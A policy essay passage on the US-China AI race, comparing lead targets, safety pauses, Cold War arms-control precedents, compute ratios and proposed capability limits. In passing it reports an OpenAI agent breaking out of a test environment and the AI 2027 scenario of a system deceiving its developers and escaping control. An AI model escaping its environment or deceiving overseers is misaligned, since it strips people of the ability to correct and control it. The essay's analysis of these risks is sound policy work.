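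They also found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser can affect safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out because it lets only the winner cause a disaster, whereas a trailing state might deploy an unsafe system of its own. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when a trailing state would do so. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or very weak, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But one that is both hostile and fairly capable cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

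China today looks more like the hostile and capable laggard than the weak one. A lead might therefore allow American laboratories to be more careful while making Chinese laboratories less so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In its short, simplified race, risky choices were linked to a player's position and the opponent's behaviour. This evidence is only suggestive, because those analyses were not planned in advance and real laboratories also face regulators and have reputations to protect.

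### Pausing with a 12-month lead

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, meaning China needs 12 months to match today's best American model. American laboratories find a serious flaw in that model and want to stop for six months to fix it. Whether they can stop depends on what the lead is for.

| Policy | Lead before | What China does | Lead after six months | Pause allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
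| Use the lead when needed | 12 months | Continues | 6 months | Yes |
| Keep at least 12 months at all times | 12 months | Continues | 6 months | No |
| Keep at least 12 months at all times | 12 months | Pauses too | 12 months | Yes |
| Keep at least 12 months at all times | 18 months | Continues | 12 months | Yes |
| Keep the lead growing | Any | Continues | 6 months shorter | No |

A government can use for safety work only the part of its lead that exceeds the minimum it has set. If the United States has a 12-month lead over China and a 12-month minimum, it must either carry on with a flawed model or make China stop as well. If China won't agree to stop, the United States can force it to only by tightening controls or by sabotage, so a safety problem in an American laboratory would become a reason to hold China back.

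Analysts measure the lead by looking back at older American models, so the pause's effect on the lead would stay hidden for a while. If China keeps up its pace, the measured lead stays at 12 months for a year after the pause begins, then drops to six when Chinese models pass the level at which the Americans stopped. A government that relied on this measure could pause without appearing to miss its target, and would learn that its lead had shrunk only when it was too late to do much about it.

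The example assumes that China advances at the same pace whatever American laboratories do. If Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models, as Anthropic says, a pause in American releases would slow them too, so a six-month pause would shorten the American lead by less than six months. Stronger evidence of distillation from Anthropic would give more reason to expect this smaller loss.

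A ratio target for compute does not conflict with a pause in the same way, because a laboratory keeps its chips when it stops training. A country with ten times its rival's compute could move half of it to safety research and still have five times its rival's total for everything else. It would lose some of its lead in models but none of its lead in compute, and could use its larger stock to recover the lost time. This is a reason for a government that wants room for caution to set its target in compute rather than in months.

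However, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms developing a dangerous technology, finds that if firms can restart after stopping, rivals' threats to resume can keep the race going beyond the point where it would otherwise end.

### Who would slow down

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should be well ahead of China, partly so that it could "cash in" some of the margin to do extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. Sullivan and Feldman make a similar suggestion, but with conditions. They describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether superintelligence is achievable, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the best models. They write that the United States could "more comfortably exercise unilateral restraint" in the world where superintelligence is achievable,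 copying is hard and China is not racing. If China is racing, they expect restraint to require an agreement, which they think would be fragile.

Anthropic believes China is racing, and its paper does not propose using any of the lead to slow down. Anthropic wants "breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms, and expects a large lead to improve the prospects for safety talks with China. In the paper's favourable scenario, American laboratories are still releasing far more capable models in 2028 and the lead is still growing. Ding replies that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants.

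McGuire thinks a smaller American lead over China is always worse, which leaves little room for giving up some of it for safety. He also thinks managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than a large American advantage. Mallaby recalled the head of a major AI laboratory telling him that the United States only had to slow China for three or four years and then "this will be over". Someone who expects to win outright in that time will see a lead as a way to finish first and will have little reason to stop along the way to work on safety.

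American companies also compete with each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the second team, whatever country that team is in. Anthropic predicts that in its favourable scenario every leading laboratory will be American. If those laboratories are only a few weeks apart, a two-year lead over China would not stop a company that pauses from losing customers to an American rival. To prevent that, the government would have to slow all of them together, or they would have to agree among themselves to slow down.

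*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such a choice. An American company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it, while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, the Americans continue because the rival is so close, and they lose control of the AI. In the other, they slow down and shut off the suspect system. The government then moves most of the trailing American companies' compute to the leading one to protect its lead.

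*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments could choose a moratorium out of self-interest. It models two countries that can each pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that is unsure of winning has less to gain from taking that risk, so uncertainty makes a pause more attractive. A government that believed its lead was secure would lack this reason for restraint, although it could pause with the least risk of being overtaken.

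The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for using a lead to improve safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how fear of a German atomic bomb pushed the United States to favour speed over safety, even after the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Late in 1944 the Allies found evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The United States had a lead of years over Germany, but the project did not slow down. The country was still at war with Japan, so it had other reasons to hurry. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

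## Goals that do not depend on the rival, and agreed ratios

A government that fears a rival's AI can aim for the capability it needs to protect itself, or for denying the rival certain military uses only, rather than for a lead. It can also agree with the rival to limit compute or how capable AI may become. Four tests help to compare these goals with a lead: whether the goal serves the government's purpose, whether anyone can check it, whether the rival can meet it and still be secure, and whether the leading country can tell when to stop.

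### How many missiles were enough

In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, needed grounds for refusing the armed forces' requests for weapons. Some Air Force generals wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles. McNamara set a criterion called assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union even after a surprise Soviet attack. In 1965 he defined unacceptable damage as killing a quarter to a third of the population and destroying about two thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered the threshold to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

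That year the Pentagon published estimates of what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached their targets.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

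Two hundred warheads would just meet the lower criterion, and 400 would exceed it. Doubling the strike from 400 to 800 warheads would destroy only one percentage point more of Soviet industry, because most of that industry was in a limited number of cities. McNamara held the force at 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines. His successors kept those numbers through most of the 1970s, even after the Soviet Union had built more.

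Assured destruction is an absolute goal for damage, but the number of missiles it requires depends partly on the enemy. Suppose a country needs 400 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy warhead can destroy half a missile on average. The country then needs 900 missiles if the enemy has 1,000 warheads, and 1,400 if the enemy has 2,000. It therefore has to add half a missile for each extra enemy warhead, whereas under a ten-to-one target it would have to add ten.

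The country can also protect the missiles it has. If it puts them on submarines that the enemy cannot find, enemy warheads will destroy almost none of them, and 400 missiles will still be enough however many warheads the enemy builds. A state with a ratio target gets no closer to it by protecting its stock, because the ratio measures only how much each side has.

The cap applied to missiles, not warheads. From 1970 the United States fitted several warheads to many of its missiles, partly as insurance against Soviet missile defences. An absolute goal limits a build-up only if officials stop expanding what they want to be able to do. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the total American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads in 1955 to 32,000 in 1967 as planners became more ambitious in choosing targets. The entry questions why a much smaller arsenal would not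 have been enough.

In January 1969 President Nixon said that he preferred "sufficiency" to either superiority or parity. His administration later defined it by four criteria. The United States should be able to retaliate after an all-out attack, give the Soviet Union no reason to strike first in a crisis, and defend itself against small or accidental attacks. It should also keep the Soviet Union from being able to do considerably more damage to American cities and industry than it would suffer itself. The last criterion is relative, since the United States could fail it without losing any missiles. David Packard, Nixon's deputy defence secretary, reportedly said that "sufficiency" was a good word for a speech but otherwise meant nothing.

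### The demand for equal numbers

Soviet land-based missiles increased from about 200 in 1964 to more than 1,500 in 1972. That May, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement that froze launchers at roughly their existing numbers. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 on land and up to 950 on submarines, and the United States 1,054 and up to 710. The agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both.

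By the standard of assured destruction, the United States had more than enough nuclear weapons. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the agreement still left it with fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. That September Congress adopted his amendment, which urged the president to seek a permanent treaty that would not limit American forces to levels below the Soviet Union's. Jackson had a reasonable military argument that the American lead in warheads might not last, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads each.

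In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers combined. The United States had fewer than that, so it could still build more under the equal limit. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had asked reporters that summer, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He doubted that either side could use an advantage when both had so many weapons. Congress wanted equal numbers anyway, partly because allies and voters could compare numbers more easily than they could judge whether a force was adequate.

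The strategist Colin Gray thought that American restraint had failed. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he wrote that the United States had "chosen only to jog while the Soviet Union has been running". In his account, Soviet planners worked to five-year plans, did not accept the American idea that both sides should remain vulnerable, and responded more to overall American military spending than to particular weapons. Gray also argued that the SALT agreements had merely recorded the existing balance.

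Gray's evidence shows that a state cannot count on its rival to stop building when it does, but not that the United States had too few missiles to retaliate, since the Soviet Union still could not destroy the American submarines at sea. His account also weakens the usual argument for restraint, because if Soviet planners took little notice of individual American weapons, building one more would not have provoked them much.

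### What would be enough AI

An absolute goal for AI would start from a list of threats. A government might decide that nobody should be able to take over its nuclear command network, shut down its power grid or steal its weapons plans. It could then hire independent teams to attack those systems with the best models available, and count the goal as met if the teams failed. Because the tests would measure the country's own defenses, officials would not need to know how many chips China had.

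A government could also work out how much compute it needs for defence. Suppose a country has 10,000 important programs, and searching each one for flaws with a new model takes 1,000 hours on one H100, or 10 million chip-hours in total. The government would need about 14,000 H100s to finish in 30 days, or about 42,000 to finish in ten. These figures stay the same if China doubles its stock of chips. But if Chinese hackers learn to exploit new flaws in ten days instead of 30, the government needs three times as many chips. The goal therefore depends on what the rival can do, but not on how many chips it has.

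A lead over China would not protect against every attacker. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including ones that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Its president, Greg Brockman, has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. A bank that repairs its software during that period is safer from Chinese hackers and from criminals in countries that no export control targets.

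Some British policies set goals that do not depend on a rival. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest budget put another £500 million into AI-based cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers could check whether hospitals meet that deadline, and China has no reason to see it as a threat.

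Sufficiency works less well for other aims, such as winning a war near Taiwan or selling more AI than China, because success can only be defined relative to China. There is also no AI equivalent of the Pentagon's 1968 table. McNamara could say that 400 warheads were enough because the Soviet Union had only so many cities, so more warheads would add little damage. Officials do not know whether the benefit of extra compute for defence levels off in the same way, or at what point.

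### Denying only military uses

A government might also try to keep its chips out of weapons programmes while selling them for everything else. Since 2007, BIS has required a licence to export certain goods to China if the exporter knows they are for military use, and in 2020 it extended the rule to more buyers connected to the armed forces. The rule has a clear purpose and does not target civilian buyers such as Chinese hospitals or shops. A government with this kind of goal can also stop adding restrictions once it has covered the uses on its list.

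Such a rule is easier to apply to goods whose military use depends on a physical property. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies began in 1987, is strictest about missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Officials can measure range and payload, although satellite launch rockets use much the same technology. No measurement distinguishes a chip used to design weapons from one used to design medicines. Intentions are no easier to judge. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, Britain, France and the United States called aircraft carriers essentially defensive at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, while Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union called them offensive.

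Chips can also change hands after a sale. An army needs only a small part of a country's compute for most purposes. If China's army needed 20,000 H100s to design weapons, that would be 0.7 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use, so the government could take them from a civilian data centre at any time.

The same arithmetic is a problem for ratio targets. If Washington halved China's compute, its army's 20,000 chips would still be only 1.4 percent of the remaining total, and civilian users would bear nearly all the loss. A ratio would restrict the army only in uses that need a large share of the country's compute, such as running millions of AI agents at once. Supporters of a ratio who cite military dangers should therefore say which of those dangers require compute on that scale.

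Controlling AI services offers a better chance of separating military from civilian use than controlling chips does. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread and developers can improve models without more hardware. It recommends combining export controls with limits on large training runs, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what users may ask a model to do and at what scale. A cloud company can cut off a customer it catches designing missiles, but Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. However, Chinese companies would have to let American firms supervise their work, and Beijing has already discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips it suspected of containing tracking devices.

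### Agreed limits on compute

The United States could try to negotiate a ratio with China instead of imposing one. China would then know how much it could build, and both governments could stop at the agreed level. But they would first have to agree on how to weight chips for performance and whether rented chips count for their owner or their user. They would also have to deal with smuggled chips, since China might have to declare hundreds of thousands whose location its government may not know.

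Inspectors would find the largest sites fairly easily. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site with 1,000 chips needs 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. To hide 280,000 chips, a tenth of the ChinaTalk estimate, a government would need 280 such buildings. Keeping them all secret for years would be hard but possible.

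Chip factories are easier to watch than small data centres because there are so few factories. Inspectors could count advanced chips as they leave the factory, give each one an ID and later check a random sample. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds a way to check what the chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then compare the snapshots from a sample of chips with those records. Both countries would have to trust the chips' built-in software, which one of them would probably have written.

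Verification also has to be more precise when the agreed ratio is high. Suppose the weaker country hides 280,000 chips. If both sides declare 10 million, the hidden chips change the balance by less than 3 percent. If the leader declares 10 million and its rival 1 million, the true ratio is 7.8 to one instead of ten to one. The leader would therefore want much more intrusive inspections than at parity, and the rival that has to accept them already resents the terms.

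Inspectors who find cheating cannot punish it themselves. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* says that no treaty can make sanctions automatic, so the other parties must decide how to respond. The United States could at least use export controls, which it already knows how to apply. The entry also says that agreed limits can move a competition into whatever they leave out, as the Washington treaty did when navies turned to aircraft carriers. Laboratories under a cap on compute would put more effort into algorithms. If they halved the compute needed for a given result each year, the same cap would allow four times as much useful work after two years.

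States have accepted less than parity when they expected to do worse without an agreement, or when they received something in return. Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American battleship tonnage in 1922 partly because it could not win a building race. The United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972 because it had more warheads. China's decision would depend on the ratio of American to Chinese compute it expected without an agreement. Rhodium Group's estimates of that ratio for 2030 range from 17 to one, under strict controls and if Chinese factories expand slowly, to 5 to one if they expand fast. An agreed ratio of ten to one would give China more compute than it could expect at 17 to one, but only half of what it could expect at 5 to one.

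American negotiators would have to offer China something beyond a numerical limit, such as a guaranteed supply of chips up to that limit. China might still refuse, because it has shown little interest in accepting formal inferiority. When the Trump administration asked it in 2020 to join nuclear talks with Russia, China refused because its arsenal was much smaller. One of its diplomats said it would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level.

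Equal limits would be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. If neither country could have more than 500,000 H100-equivalents at one site, SpaceX would have to remove more than half of the chips at Colossus 2, while Huawei could make its Inner Mongolia data centre six times as large. Gray saw the same effect in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, whose equal limits suited the Soviet Union because it was nearly a decade behind in that technology.

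### Limits on how capable AI becomes

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The goal is therefore relative to human ability rather than to another country. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

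OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. It says it paused work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its agents broke out of a test environment in September. But as Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair criticism until someone proposes a number.

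On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

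The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

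A forum post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), objects that different companies' scores are not comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.67. Only the second would already have crossed a limit of 0.70, though both predict the passage equally well. An outside body could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

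Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost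 three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Citing Anthropic's post, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

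Outsiders would have to check such figures inside the companies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk-assessment staff. No Chinese laboratory has to do the same, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a limit that outsiders could check only at American companies.

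A common limit also conflicts with keeping a lead. Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead when they reach the limit and need 12 months to develop the required monitoring. Chinese laboratories reach the same limit after nine months, and for the last three months the two countries are level. China would have less to fear from such a limit than from an American lead of any size. But a government with a lag target could not accept a common limit that lasted longer than the amount of lead it could lose and still meet its target.

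### The Manchester Compact and talks with China

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham wants AI to do what people want, and he wants people to be able to stop it. He also wants developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check them, and the public to be confident that AI is a force for good. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, is to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

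None of these principles sets a number or depends on who is ahead. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact could include both governments, whereas OpenAI's proposal is addressed to companies. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and governments could promise to keep control without knowing how. The institute itself warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now it has no domestic example to show other countries.

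The United States and China have agreed on general principles before. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI in 2024. In May 2024 they held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement.

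The Biden administration got its most specific result with China in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other complies. The commitment may hold anyway, because each has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, and a country can keep the commitment as easily with few chips as with many. Under Trump, the two governments have also bargained over chips, but as part of trade deals rather than to set a limit on both countries.

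### Whether a government can ignore its rival

| Goal | Purpose it serves | How officials can check it | Whether the rival can be secure | When the leader can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-to-one ratio without agreement | Outproducing the rival | Estimates of the rival's stock | Only through other means, such as nuclear weapons | Only while the rival stops |
| Sufficiency | Defence against named threats | Tests of a country's own systems | Yes, if the capability is defensive | When the systems pass |
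| Denial of military uses | Slowing particular weapons | Supervision of cloud customers; very hard for chips already sold | Mostly | When controls cover the listed uses |
| Agreed ratio of compute | A predictable balance | Inspections, stricter for a higher ratio | If it accepts the ratio | At the agreed level |
| Common limit on capability | Human control of AI | No accepted measure yet | Yes, if the limit applies to everyone | At the limit, until safeguards improve |

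Critics can argue that goals stated in absolute terms are often relative. Nixon's fourth criterion is an example, and a promise of "enough compute for national security" could easily become another. One way to check is to ask officials whether they would change their target if the rival's stock doubled. If they would double it too, they have a ratio target.

A more serious objection is that a fixed goal may fail if the rival gets far ahead. McNamara could be content with 400 surviving warheads because a Soviet build-up would not reduce the damage they could do. But a rival with far more capable AI might find submarines at sea or break into command networks, and a force that had been sufficient for decades could suddenly be too small. If AI improves itself quickly, a government may not have time to notice the problem and set a new goal. People who expect this have good reason to want some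 lead.

McNamara dealt with a weaker form of the problem by planning for a greater Soviet threat than his intelligence agencies expected, which made American forces larger than the best estimates required. A government could do the same for AI by testing its defences against models somewhat better than any it believes China has. It would need access to models that good, which is a limited relative requirement. A lead of some months in testing would be enough, and the government could get it by improving its own models without reducing the number of chips in China.
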